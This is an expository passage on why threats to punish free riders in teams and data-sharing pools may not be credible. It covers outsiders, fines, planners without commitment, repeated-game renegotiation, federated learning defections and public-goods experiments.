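Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who has a claim on the output whenever it falls short. The outsider doesn't need to work or monitor anyone, only to want the 3,990 and refuse to cancel the contract. At equilibrium the partners produce 4,000 and keep all of it. Holmstrom sees this as one reason that firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships. The lecture notes *Moral Hazard* give debt as an everyday example, in which creditors collect the group penalty.

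In the data pool, unlike in the team, the coordinator can see each agent's submission, so it can punish only the offender. But its threat is less credible, because nobody receives what the offender loses when the coordinator withholds data. The team's threat is credible because somebody wants the forfeited output and therefore has a reason to enforce the punishment.

### The outsider who profits from failure

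The outsider earns nothing when the team succeeds and a great deal when it fails, so, as *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (Eswaran and Kotwal, 1984) points out, it can gain by secretly bribing one partner to work less. Suppose it offers one partner 1,100 to work 9.9 days. Output is then 3,990, and the outsider collects all of it and keeps 2,890 after the bribe. The bribed partner gets more than the 1,000 it would have earned honestly, and the other three have worked ten days for nothing. Eswaran and Kotwal think this may be why firms spend so much on supervision when a group penalty would cost almost nothing to run.

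Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, answers with a payment scheme that gives the outsider no reason to cheat. 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of the debate, details this reply. If the partners can see the output, and only slacking can reduce it, then a shortfall reveals the bribe. They can dismiss the outsider and give the forfeited output to charity. Competition from other people willing to do the job for nothing would also keep the outsider honest, as would a fixed fee regardless of the team's results.

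These replies do little to solve the problem, as 鵜野 also explains. Partners who can dismiss the outsider can use that power to get their 3,990 back, and then the group penalty is no more believable than before. Machines break down, so a shortfall doesn't prove a bribe. In a large firm, the workers may not know whether they reached the target. When Du Pont tied pay in its fibres division to profits in 1988, a union representative asked how the workers could check. An outsider on a fixed fee has no reason to cause failure, but also has no reason to enforce the penalty. A charity that receives the forfeits could bribe a worker just as the outsider could.

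A data pool can have the same problem. Suppose the coordinator owns the right to sell access. A free rider that has collected nothing would pay up to 1.79 for the other agents' 480 points, so a coordinator that wants money will refuse to give them away, even if it has not committed to refusing. But this coordinator earns nothing from agents that comply. It can secretly offer one of them full access for 0.15 with no data collection. That agent's loss, including the fee, falls from 0.4 to 0.36, the coordinator earns 0.15, and the loss of each of the other 24 agents rises by 0.008 because the pool has fewer points. Each further deal of this kind shrinks the pool again.

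### A fine that the other agents want to collect

Rasmusen looks for a team contract that needs no outsider. If output falls short, the team picks one member at random, fines it, and divides the fine and the output among the rest. The average payment is the same as under equal sharing, so this would not deter people who don't mind risk, but people who dislike risk enough, or have enough to lose, would rather work. Rasmusen's harsher "massacre" contract fines everyone except one randomly chosen member, who takes everything. This is the riskiest possible lottery, so it works whenever any contract that shares out all the output works.

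These contracts are attractive because once the team has drawn the lot, somebody gains from the punishment and will veto forgiveness. Before the draw, though, all the members would prefer to cancel it. Rasmusen suggests making the draw automatic and immediate, or holding it after the work is done but before anyone knows the output. Anyone who objects at that point reveals that they shirked, since the lottery can't hurt a team that has met its target.

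In a data pool, the coordinator doesn't need to pick at random. *Joint Production in Teams* gives a general condition for when a team can reach efficiency while sharing out everything, with no member owing money. In almost all cases, it is enough for output to have more separate dimensions than the number of choices the members make divided by one less than the number of members. With 25 agents who each choose one number, the threshold is 25/24, so two dimensions are enough. A coordinator that counts each agent's submissions has 25 dimensions, compared with one for a team that sees only its total.

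The coordinator can therefore replace withholding with a fine that it passes on to the other agents. Suppose a free rider that brings nothing pays a fine of 0.195 and still receives the full pool. Its loss is 0.403, so it would have done better to contribute. Each of the other 24 agents receives 0.0081 from the fine, a little less than the 0.0083 it lost through the missing points. They would have preferred the free rider to contribute, so they have no reason to provoke a breach. But once the breach has happened, they would rather collect the fine than forgive it.

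A fine above 0.192, the free rider's gain, deters free riding, and a fine below 0.2, the total harm to the other agents, keeps them from profiting from a breach. The range between these limits is only 0.008 wide because a lone free rider barely raises the total loss. A coordinator that misjudges costs by more than about 4% will set the fine outside this range. Setting it too high seems the safer mistake, as long as the other agents have no say in whether a submission counts.

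### A planner who has to mean it

Implementation theory treats the question more generally. A planner wants to choose the best outcome for the circumstances, which only the agents know. In the standard approach, the planner announces which outcome will follow from each combination of the agents' reports, and a machine could then apply the rule. To make the agents report truthfully, these schemes often attach terrible outcomes to combinations of reports that do not occur at equilibrium.

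*The Theory of Implementation When the Planner Is a Player* (Baliga, Corchon and Sjöström, 1997) studies a planner who cannot commit in advance to how it will respond to reports. The planner hears the reports and then does whatever seems best given its own aims and beliefs. It can still respond to an unexpected report with an unpleasant outcome, but only one it would choose under some belief about the circumstances.

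If at least three agents know the truth, honest reporting is always an equilibrium, because the coordinator can side with the majority when one agent disagrees. But there are bad equilibria too. Suppose three laboratories know whether a shared instrument was faulty last year. If they all say it was fine whether or not it was, the coordinator learns nothing and might compromise by giving last year's records half weight. One laboratory could object that the instrument was faulty. If that laboratory would benefit from having the records thrown out even when the instrument was fine, the coordinator has no reason to believe the objection. If it would benefit only when the instrument really was faulty, the objection is believable and the bad equilibrium breaks down.

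A planner with commitment can also get the first laboratory to tell the truth by offering a reward that the laboratory would want only if its objection were true. Without commitment, the planner has no reason to give the reward once it has the information. Baliga and colleagues give an example of a goal that a planner can achieve only with commitment. They also give an example of a goal that it can achieve only without commitment, because a planner who understands what the agents are doing can respond in ways that a fixed rule cannot.

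In the 25-agent example, the coordinator knows what data costs and how many points each agent brought. Its best response is to share regardless of what agents bring, so a threat to withhold data is not credible. Exclusion could be credible if an agent's shortfall revealed something that made the coordinator want to exclude it. For example, a hospital that cannot produce its records may also be unable to keep other hospitals' patient data safe. Announcing that such a hospital would be excluded would be a warning in Schelling's sense, which needs no commitment because the coordinator would want to exclude it anyway.

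*Credible Implementation* (Corchon, Chakravorti and Wilkie, 1993) starts from the same complaint, that designers generally wouldn't want to carry out the rewards and punishments in their own mechanisms. Baliga and colleagues describe its mechanism as run by a well-meaning "keeper" who draws no conclusions from the reports. The keeper may choose only outcomes that the planner's goal would call for in some circumstances.

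The results for economies in which people trade goods they already own are mostly negative. A credible mechanism exists if the planner will accept any efficient division of the goods that doesn't give everything to one person. No credible mechanism exists if the planner also requires individual rationality, meaning that nobody ends up worse off than without trade, or if the planner wants a fair division. Data-sharing mechanisms usually aim for both efficiency and individual rationality, but data is unlike the goods in these economies, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly.

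The main implication, which Corchon and colleagues call paradoxical, is that a designer can be worse off for having too much information. The hospital example suggests why. A coordinator can credibly threaten to exclude agents it has real doubts about, but if it is sure every agent is trustworthy, its only sensible choice is to share everything, so it has no credible threat.

Baliga and colleagues also mention work by Eric Maskin and John Moore on groups that have no planner, such as a research consortium run by its members. In such groups the mechanism is a kind of constitution, and the agents may renegotiate whatever it prescribes. Renegotiation weakens the threat of exclusion but need not destroy it, provided that members can pay one another. Suppose the members exclude a free rider that has collected nothing, and then bargain with it. Access is worth 1.79 to the free rider, and the others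 lose nothing by selling it. If they split the gain evenly, the free rider pays 0.90 and has a loss of 1.10, far more than the 0.4 it would have had by contributing. Free riding is better than contributing only if the free rider can buy its way back in for less than 0.192, about a ninth of what access is worth. The threat fails if members readmit free riders for almost nothing, as they will if they cannot take money and don't like to say no.

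### Breaking the rule unseen

The coordinator may also break its rule without anyone knowing. *Credible Auctions: A Trilemma* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies this problem in auctions. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the auctioneer can claim that somebody bid 95 and charge the winner 95. The winner sees only its own bid and the price, so it can't tell that the claim is false. Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can never gain by breaking the rules in a way that could look innocent to every bidder.

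Under standard assumptions, among auctions that earn the seller the most revenue, the first-price auction is the only credible one with sealed bids, and the ascending auction is the only credible one in which bidders have no reason to bid anything but their true value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid and so knows the price is right. The trilemma in the title is that no such auction is sealed, truthful and credible at once.

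Under this test, unlike Selten's, the auctioneer is assumed to deviate only in ways the bidders wouldn't notice. In a data pool, each agent sees what it submitted and what it got back, but not what anyone else got back. If the coordinator returns finished models, it can give the full model to a friend that contributed nothing, and the other agents will see only that their models are very slightly worse than expected. It can also return a worse model to an agent that did its share and blame poor data from the others.

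How much a coordinator can hide depends on the rule. When two agents swap data one for one, each can count what it receives. Under the cross-checking rule that adds noise to data, an agent gets the clean sample along with the noisy points, so it can check whether the coordinator used the right amount of noise. But it cannot tell whether the coordinator added any noise to the others' data. Leniency undermines the threat, and agents can rarely detect it when the coordinator is lenient with someone else, though they can often tell when it is too harsh with them.

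### Ways to bind the coordinator

A contract could require the coordinator to withhold data from a free rider, but someone would have to complain if it didn't. Sharing the pool with the free rider does no harm to the other 24 agents. Their loss comes from the missing 20 points, so a court would find little to compensate them for. A contract that sets a fine of up to 0.2 would be easier to enforce, because the fine doesn't exceed the harm and the agents who are owed the money have a reason to sue.

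The contract would also have to bind the agents who contributed. Each of them has a copy of the pool and can pass it on to the excluded agent at no cost, which would defeat the threat even if the coordinator never relented. With 24 possible sellers of the same data, the price would probably fall close to zero.

Reputation may be enough to make the coordinator punish if it will run other pools. Forgiving a free rider saves it 1.79 now, but it loses 16 in the next pool if the agents there conclude that the threat is empty. If the two pools are alike and count equally, the coordinator has reason to be firm if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance of a next one. But future agents have to find out whether it relented, and leniency is easy to hide. The reasoning also fails in a pool that everyone knows to be the last, and this can make the threat fail in earlier pools too. 鵜野 gives the example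 of a manager close to retirement. Workers expect the manager to cheat in the final year, so they dismiss the manager a year early. The manager then has reason to cheat in the year before that, and so on back to the first day.

One could also choose a coordinator with different aims. A coordinator who doesn't care about the agents has no reason to relent, but also has no reason to be firm, as Gaynor's critics say of the outsider on a fixed fee. Another option is a coordinator who cares about equality. Baliga and colleagues recall Amartya Sen's argument that if the head of a family is egalitarian, each member comes to treat the others' interests as their own, and no one needs to commit to an incentive scheme beforehand.

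In the 25-agent pool, the coordinator can deter free riding without withholding data if it can move money between agents. It gives everyone all the data, then uses payments to make all 25 losses equal. Each agent then bears a twenty-fifth of the total loss whatever it does, so it wants the total to be as small as possible. A free rider that contributed nothing would have to pay 0.192 and would end up with a loss of 0.4003 instead of 0.4. The coordinator prefers to follow this plan at every stage. However, it needs to know what each agent really spent, and agents who expect it to equalize losses have a reason to exaggerate their spending.

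Secure hardware removes the coordinator's choice about whether to carry out the threat. Huang and colleagues suggest it for a different purpose, to keep agents that train a model together from seeing intermediate versions. These may be better than the degraded model that the coordinator plans to give a free rider at the end, in which case the punishment has no effect. The mechanism would run either in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that keeps its computations hidden, or in obfuscated software, whose workings nobody can read. The agents would see only the final output.

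The same seal can bind the coordinator. If the agents encrypt their data so that only a published program inside the sealed processor can read it, the coordinator never has a copy to give away. Even if Huang and colleagues' mechanism is "merely a deterrent", the sealed program must be able to train a degraded model, or the threat isn't credible. The agents also need to know who can update the program, since anyone who can could cancel the punishment, and they have to trust the chip's maker. The seal doesn't stop an agent from passing on its finished model.

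A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by a fixed rule, is well suited to enforcing the fine. Each agent deposits 0.195 before anyone collects data. An agent that submits its 20 points gets the deposit back. If an agent submits nothing, the program divides its deposit among the other 24, and the agent still receives the full pool. An agent that submits only some of its points loses a proportional part of its deposit. Because the program applies the fine automatically, a kind-hearted coordinator has no chance to waive it.

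Deposits don't suit every pool. 鵜野 notes that members may not have the money to post bonds, though here the deposit is slightly less than what an agent spends on its data. Hospitals and publicly funded laboratories may not be allowed to stake money. The program also can't detect whether an agent has collected any data. A ledger can prove that a file hasn't changed since the agent submitted it, but somebody still has to examine the records and approve them. That person can be lenient or take a bribe, just as the coordinator could.

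## Repeated collaboration: punishment by the other agents

Agents that pool data every year can punish each other without a committed coordinator or a deposit. If a hospital contributes no records this year, the others can stop sending it theirs next year. Whether they would do so depends on how much they would lose by excluding it.

### How patient the agents have to be

Suppose the 25 agents estimate a new quantity every year, so last year's data is no use, and each brings 20 data points. They all hand over their data at the same time, so an agent that brings nothing still gets the other 480 points, and the others find out afterwards. Its loss that year is 0.208 instead of 0.4.

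The agent's *discount factor*, δ, determines how much the later years matter to it. This number between 0 and 1 measures how much the agent values the next round relative to this one. With a δ of 0.9, a loss of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and a loss of 1 the year after counts as 0.81. The discount factor also reflects the chance that there will be no next round. An agent that cares equally about both years, but sees a 30% chance that the pool will shut down before the second, has a δ of 0.7.

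If a breach raises the offender's loss to P in every later year, the offender saves 0.4 − 0.208 now and loses an extra P − 0.4 each year from then on. Those later losses are worth (P − 0.4) × δ/(1 − δ) today. They outweigh the saving when

δ ≥ (0.4 − 0.208) / (P − 0.208)

If a breach permanently returns the agents to the free-riding equilibrium, where each contributes 4 points, P is 1.04 and the threshold is 0.23. If a breach ends sharing altogether and every agent works alone, P is 2 and the threshold is 0.11, so an agent that cares only an eighth as much about next year as about this year would still contribute.

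Agents must be more patient to sustain larger contributions. At 100 points each, an agent's loss is 1.04, while a free rider's is only 0.042. Threatening to stop all sharing after a breach then deters free riding only if δ is at least 0.51. Threatening to return to the free-riding equilibrium would not deter anyone here, because the loss in that equilibrium is also 1.04. At 150 points each, the threat to stop all sharing works only if δ is at least 0.76, and this threshold approaches 1 as contributions approach the data-maximising 198.

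All of this agrees with the *folk theorem*. As stated in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989), the theorem holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the others can force on it. The worst the others can do to an agent in the data pool is make it work alone, for a loss of 2, so patient agents could sustain any common contribution from 3 to 197 points. That range includes the efficient contribution of 20, but the theorem gives no reason to expect agents to settle on it.

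### Choosing a punishment

The simplest punishment, which James Friedman analysed in 1971, is to return to a one-round equilibrium. The threat is credible because no agent gains by departing from an equilibrium alone, but the punishment is often mild. In the 1980s Dilip Abreu showed how to look for the harshest credible punishment, which is to switch to the equilibrium of the repeated game that is worst for the offender. If the offender resists, its punishment starts again from the beginning. In their 1986 proof of the folk theorem, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin also made sure that players who carry out a punishment end up better off than players who shirk it.

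In the 25-agent pool, the harshest one-round equilibrium for the offender is the one in which it collects all 100 points. Its loss is then the same as if it worked alone, and the others do slightly better than under the even split.

The table compares the options, including a milder one from the next part.

| What follows a breach | Offender's loss per round | Each other agent's loss per round | Lowest discount factor that deters |
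|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding, evenly split, for good | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.23 |
| Offender collects 100 points and the others none, for good | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Sharing stops for good | 2 | 2 | 0.11 |
| The others exclude the offender for good | 2 | 0.408 | 0.11 |
| For one round, the offender brings 21 points and receives 36 | 1.96, then 0.4 | 0.3996, then 0.4 | 0.12 |

Ending the pool and excluding only the offender deter equally well, but ending the pool leaves each of the other agents 1.6 a year worse off. With exclusion, they lose only the offender's 20 data points, which raises their loss from 0.400 to 0.408, so the threat of exclusion is much more credible.

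Exclusion works only if none of the 24 passes the data on. In a one-off pool little stops them from doing so, but in a repeated collaboration the others can exclude anyone who does, provided they find out. According to a review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the usual proof of the folk theorem supports punishment in the same way. Punishing is rational there only because the original offender would punish an agent that let the offence go.

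### When everyone would rather forget it

Ray (2006) gives an example in his lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*. Two players meet twice. In the first round they can get 4 each, but either could get 5 by deviating. The second round has a good equilibrium, worth 3 to each player, and a bad one, worth 1. If they agree to play the bad one after a deviation, deviating gains 1 now and loses 2 later, so players who are patient enough cooperate. But suppose they can talk again before the second round. Whatever happened in the first, both would rather have 3 than 1, so they choose the good equilibrium. Both players expect this, so they no longer cooperate in the first round.

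*Renegotiation* means agreeing, after a breach, to drop a punishment that would hurt the punishers too. Farrell and Maskin, and independently Douglas Bernheim and Ray, proposed a test for threats that survive it. An equilibrium is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the players never reach a situation where they would all prefer to switch to what the same equilibrium prescribes for another situation. None of the four permanent punishments in the table passes, because all 25 agents would be better off going back to 20 points each. The temptation to forgive is much stronger after sharing stops, when each innocent agent would gain 1.6 a year, than after an exclusion, when each would gain 0.008.

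A punishment can pass the test if the offender bears part of the burden of carrying it out. Farrell and Maskin show that two patient players can sustain an outcome if each can be punished in a way that leaves the other at least as well off as under normal cooperation, and leaves the offender worse off even if it resists as well as it can. The players carry out the punishment for some rounds and then return to normal cooperation.

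The last row of the table applies this to the data pool. The offender must first hand over 21 points, and then it gets only 36 of the others' 480. It complies because its loss is 1.96, slightly less than the 2 it would have by refusing and working alone. The others have 501 points and a loss of 0.3996, so they very slightly prefer punishing to forgiving. Everything returns to normal after a year, yet the punishment deters almost as well as permanent exclusion.

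A harsher version would work less well. If the offender got nothing back, it would lose 4.97 that year, and it would accept this only if its discount factor were at least 0.65. With a lower discount factor, it would leave for good.

Farrell and Maskin consider only two players. With more, as Ray notes, groups of players can also make deals among themselves. For example, one of the 24 could quietly sell the offender the missing 444 points.

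Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in Farrell and Maskin's proof, gave a counterexample, and repaired the result with slightly stricter conditions. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every finite two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that passes the test when players are patient enough. But free riding for ever also passes, because an equilibrium that prescribes the same thing in every situation gives players nothing better to switch to. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* contrasts Farrell and Maskin's results with David Pearce's more pessimistic argument that players may be unable to sustain the greatest possible cooperation because no sufficiently severe punishment is credible. It also notes that these definitions don't settle what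 happens when one player proposes forgiveness and another refuses.

### A consortium of companies

The most detailed application to shared models is *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* by Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021). "Cross-silo" means the agents are organisations, such as banks or the 17 partners in the drug-research project MELLODDY, rather than millions of phones. They retrain their shared model regularly as new data comes in, and each time an agent decides how many of its own records to use. It already has the records, so using fewer saves it only computing.

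Leaving out fixed fees, an agent that uses x records has a cost of

ρ/√(BG) + Ex

where B is the number of records all the agents use together, G is the number of training iterations, ρ is how much the agent values accuracy, and E is its cost of processing one record.

In a single round, an agent adds records until the total reaches the amount it considers worthwhile, which is ∛(ρ²/4GE²). Agents that value accuracy highly relative to their costs want the largest total, so they use all their data. Further down the ranking, one agent may need only part of its data to reach the total it wants. Every agent below that one uses nothing, because the total is already more than it wants. If no two agents have the same ratio of ρ to E, this is the only equilibrium.

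In Zhang and colleagues' basic simulation, 100 agents each have 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and their valuations are spread evenly from 1 to 100. By the paper's formulas, 50 agents use all their images, one uses about 5,000, and 49 free ride. Doubling the number of agents to 200 also doubles the images available, to two million, but raises the number in use only from about 505,000 to 626,000, and 137 agents free ride.

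Many of these free riders would contribute if the others did too. One more image from a single agent improves the model too little to be worth processing. But if 48 free riders each add an image, each of them gets 48 times the improvement while processing only one. Under the cooperative strategy, the free riders for whom this is worthwhile all contribute the same amount, and every other agent does what it would have done anyway. The amount can be at most the level at which the least interested of the new contributors would be no better off than in the one-round equilibrium.

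If any agent uses less data than agreed, all the agents play the one-round equilibrium in every later round. For this threat to work, as in the 25-agent example, an agent's discount factor must be at least its gain from the breach divided by the gap between its cost under punishment and its cost in the round of the breach. Zhang and colleagues calculate this threshold for every agent and use the highest. A server can then search for the largest amount of data that all the agents will stick to.

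The abstract reports up to 99.3% fewer free riders and up to 82.3% more data, both with a discount factor of 0.8 but from different runs. With 200 agents, the number of free riders falls from 137 to 1. With 181 agents, the number of images in use rises from 610,000 to 1,112,299, an increase equal to 119 former free riders using 4,221 images each. The higher total is still only 61% of the images available.

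Patience affects contributions here, as it does in the 25-agent pool. In the basic simulation, the new contributors use about 8,000 images each at a discount factor of 0.8, and all 10,000 once it reaches 0.87. Zhang and colleagues also report that the number of contributors doesn't depend on the discount factor, but this cannot hold when the discount factor is low. By their formula, the least interested of the new contributors needs a discount factor above about 0.51 to contribute even a few images.

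They compare this strategy with a method that detects free riders and leaves out their updates, and with a contract that pays for contributions. The strategy brings in more contributors and more data than either. Under the contract, only 20% of the agents train at all.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that the server can verify contributions, for instance with trusted hardware, that everyone knows how much data everyone else used, and that the agents truthfully report their ratios of value to cost. An agent could instead report a low enough ratio to stay on the list of permitted free riders and keep getting the model. Zhang and colleagues leave aside both this problem and incomplete information.

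The punishment itself is more doubtful. In the 181-agent run, a single company's breach would take the model from 1.1 million images back to 610,000, permanently and for everyone. It is hard to believe that the other 180 companies would accept this when they could call the offender and start again.

### Punishing agents who did nothing wrong

If agents can only guess at one another's contributions, they sometimes have to carry out punishments even when nobody has cheated. The classic treatment, *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), models a cartel whose firms have agreed to hold back output but can see only the market price. A low price may mean that a rival is secretly selling more, or merely that demand is weak. The firms cooperate as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it falls below, they compete for several periods and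 then return to cooperating. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a spell of weak demand. The firms know this, but they still compete after a low price because cheating would otherwise be profitable.

The harm from such mistakes depends on how well the evidence separates honest agents from free riders. Suppose an honest agent in the 25-agent pool fails a check in 5% of rounds and a free rider fails in 50%. The punishment must be large enough that a free rider loses more from the extra 45 percentage points of failures than the 0.192 it saves. An honest agent then loses at least 0.192 × 5/45, or about 0.02, per round through undeserved punishments. This raises its loss from 0.40 to 0.42, which seems acceptable.

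Now suppose the agents can judge only the pooled estimate, as the firms can judge only the price, and everyone is punished when the estimate looks bad. One free rider reduces the pool from 500 points to 480, which is hard to detect. If that raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 7%, false alarms add at least 0.48 to each agent's loss per round, more than doubling it to 0.88. If the chance rises only to 6%, the loss is 1.36, and the agents would do better to accept free riding, which gives a loss of 1.04.

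If everyone can see who contributed what, the threat of having to work alone is stronger in larger groups, because working alone is worse in comparison. For this threat to sustain efficient contributions, agents need a discount factor of at least 0.25 in a group of 4, 0.11 in a group of 25 and 0.05 in a group of 100. But larger groups take more work to monitor. If a group of 25 could audit each member only once in twenty rounds on average, permanent exclusion would deter only agents with a discount factor of at least 0.71.

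### A known last round

Suppose everyone knows that the pool will close after ten years. Nobody can punish a breach in year ten, so in that year the agents play a one-round equilibrium. If there is only one such equilibrium, as in Zhang and colleagues' model when agents' ratios differ, they will play it whatever happened in year nine. A breach in year nine then also goes unpunished, and cooperation unravels back to year one, as in 鵜野's example of the manager close to retirement. Zhang and colleagues' strategy therefore needs a collaboration with no fixed end.

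The 25 identical agents can do better because they have several one-round equilibria to choose from. In year ten, they can split the 100 points evenly if everyone has complied, and otherwise leave the offender to collect them all. This raises the offender's loss by 0.96 in year ten, which deters a breach in year nine if its discount factor is at least 0.20. The other 24 agents each have a loss of 1 when the offender collects everything, compared with 1.04 under the even split, so they would not gain by forgiving. Contributions of 20 points can therefore last through year nine.

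Ray describes a stranger case, in which cooperation breaks down at regular intervals. A lender can choose which of two projects a borrower may invest in. The borrower earns more from one of them, but the lender is indifferent, so after a default it can impose the worse project at no cost. The more rounds remain, the larger the loan this threat can support. But the worse project can only take loans up to a certain size. Once the borrower can be trusted with more than that, the lender would lose money by imposing the worse project, so the threat is no longer credible. With one more round remaining, the loan drops back to its original size, and it grows again as the number of remaining rounds increases.

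Real players don't always follow this logic to the end, as Selten's laboratory subjects showed. *SODE* (2026), a study of how language-model agents behave in groups, cites an earlier finding that players who keep cooperating can reduce the collapse in cooperation near a known last round.

### Agents that leave

Training a shared model can take hundreds of rounds, and each agent can choose when to leave. *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning and How to Prevent Them* (Han, Patel and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that want a certain accuracy on their own data and don't value any improvement beyond that. Every round uses some of an agent's resources, so the agent leaves for good as soon as the current model is accurate enough. Threats don't help, because the server cannot take back a model it has already sent out.

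When such an agent leaves, the others lose access to its data. In one experiment on classifying small photographs, average accuracy peaked at about 46% before any agent left and had fallen to about 22% after 500 iterations.

A departure does no harm if the model is already good enough for everyone. To prevent harmful departures, Han and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps all the agents slightly dissatisfied until the model suits them all. When an agent gets close to its target, the server adjusts the next updates to improve the model for the others while avoiding the directions that would satisfy that agent. Han and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, training then reaches a good model without anyone leaving. The proof assumes that one model can serve every agent, and the server has to rely on agents' reports of their own accuracy.

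Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, object that earlier work on repeated federated learning, including that of Zhang and colleagues, ignores the possibility that agents leave. In their model, agents hold equal amounts of data from different distributions, and each decides in every round whether to take part. A larger group trains a better model, but the model suits an agent less the further its data is from the group's average. In one setting, with 25 agents and moderately large differences in their data, five neighbouring agents train together and the other 20 stay out. It is also always an equilibrium for nobody to take part. In the repeated game, agents can respond to a breach by switching permanently from an equilibrium where some train together to the one where nobody does. But the only disadvantage of taking part in this model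 is a worse fit, so the five already want to stay and the threat has little to deter.

An agent can also leave and rejoin under a new name. If the pool gives newcomers full access at once, an offender can do this every year, with a loss of 0.208 each time. Hospitals can't easily do this, but small firms and anonymous contributors can. One remedy is to limit every newcomer's access at first. If a newcomer has to bring 20 points and gets only 180 of the others' points in its first year, its loss that year is 0.7 instead of 0.4. This stops agents with a discount factor of 0.64 or more from breaching and re-entering, but honest newcomers also bear the higher loss.

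The pool's members also have to decide who may enter. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (2026) studies agents who choose how much noise to add to their data. It calls a coalition stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider can validly enter. It also mentions an alternative in which existing members can veto a newcomer, and a group that relies on exclusion needs something like that veto.

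Departures can also set off further departures. *Strategic Network Abandonment* (2025) models a network whose members leave when they can do better outside. Each exit makes the network less valuable to those who remain, so a small improvement in the outside option can start a cascade. The paper proves that the same group survives regardless of the order in which members leave, even if they look ahead.

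A better outside option also weakens the threat of exclusion. If a company started selling a dataset that would give each of the 25 agents a loss of 0.405, an excluded offender could buy it and face that loss instead of 2. Exclusion would then deter only agents with a discount factor of at least about 0.97. Excluding one offender would also make all the others leave, because the pool gives each member a loss of 0.400 with 25 members but 0.408 with 24, which is worse than the dataset.

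Kim, Choi and colleagues call this a "domino exit" in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025). In their model, the share of agents that take part in one round determines the share in the next. There may be a tipping point, above which participation recovers after a shock and below which it keeps falling. They prove that no tipping point exists if the response is always damped, so that a drop of ten percentage points in one round leads to a drop of clearly less than ten in the next. A platform can work towards a damped response by not making rewards and sanctions too sensitive to short-run changes in participation.

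Sanctions that are too weak leave it profitable to game the platform's metrics, meaning to raise one's measured performance without doing anything useful, while sanctions that are too strong deter helpful cooperation that looks suspicious. In the paper's simulations where 30% of agents game the metrics, making sanctions five times as strong raises welfare only from 0.316 to 0.340, compared with 0.952 when no agents do, and hardly changes participation. The gaming agents have fixed strategies, so a sanction cannot persuade them to become honest.

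Kim and colleagues state as a proposition that the weakest sanction that stops harmful gaming is never stronger than the strongest one that helpful cooperation can survive. This doesn't follow from their assumptions, and their own proof allows that the range between the two may be empty. Suppose gaming gains an agent 10, cooperation gains it 1, and each triggers exactly one audit flag. Stopping the gaming then takes a sanction of 10 per flag, but any sanction above 1 ends the cooperation.

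## What laboratory experiments show about unused threats

By Selten's test, free riders should ignore a threat from selfish players who would lose money by carrying it out. Economists have tested this prediction in *public-goods games*, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. Players in these games face the same temptation to free ride as members of a data pool.

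### Punishing at one's own expense

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each of ten periods, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each player finished the period with 32 tokens. A lone free rider finished with 44 and the other three with 24.

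The same students also played ten periods in which they could punish other group members by assigning them points after seeing what each had contributed. Each point took away a tenth of the recipient's earnings for that period. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Some groups stayed together for all ten periods, and others changed at random after each one. Everyone knew which period was the last, and the screen listed contributions in a random order so that nobody could track another player between periods.

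If all players wanted only money and knew this about one another, nobody would punish in the last period, so by backward reasoning nobody would punish or contribute in any period. The table gives the average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

| Groups | Periods | No punishment possible | Punishment possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | All ten | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing | Last | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | All ten | 7.5 | 17.0 |
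| Fixed | Last | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it, so players were reacting to the threat before anyone had carried it out. In the last period with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens, even though nobody could gain anything by punishing in that period.

The players did carry out the threat, however. In fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points on average and so lost about two thirds of their earnings. Three points would have been enough to deter a lone free rider, since they reduce the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 30.8, less than the 32 earned by contributing. Punishment was so common at first that groups earned about 40% less than they did without it. Fixed groups earned more than groups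 without punishment from the fourth period, and changing groups did so only from the ninth. In the last period, the gains were about 20% and 10%. Fehr and Gächter conclude that a group has to punish some people before its threat is fully credible. In fixed groups, 89% of the players who were punished for holding something back contributed more in the next period.

Fehr and Gächter think that players punish because they are angry. They asked 33 other people to imagine contributing 16 in a group where two others contributed 14 and 18 and the fourth contributed 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median anger towards the fourth member was 6. When the first three contributions were 3, 5 and 7 instead, the median was 4. This supports Jack Hirshleifer and Robert Frank's older idea that emotions make threats credible, without commitment in Schelling's sense, by making people want to carry them out.

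Players may also have contributed only because they had experienced punishment. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, tested this with a game modelled on Fehr and Gächter's changing groups. In one version, players learned how much others had punished them only after all ten periods, so they could react only to the punishment they expected. They found that fear of punishment can raise contributions as much as punishment itself. Players kept paying to punish even though it could not change anyone's behaviour before the game ended.

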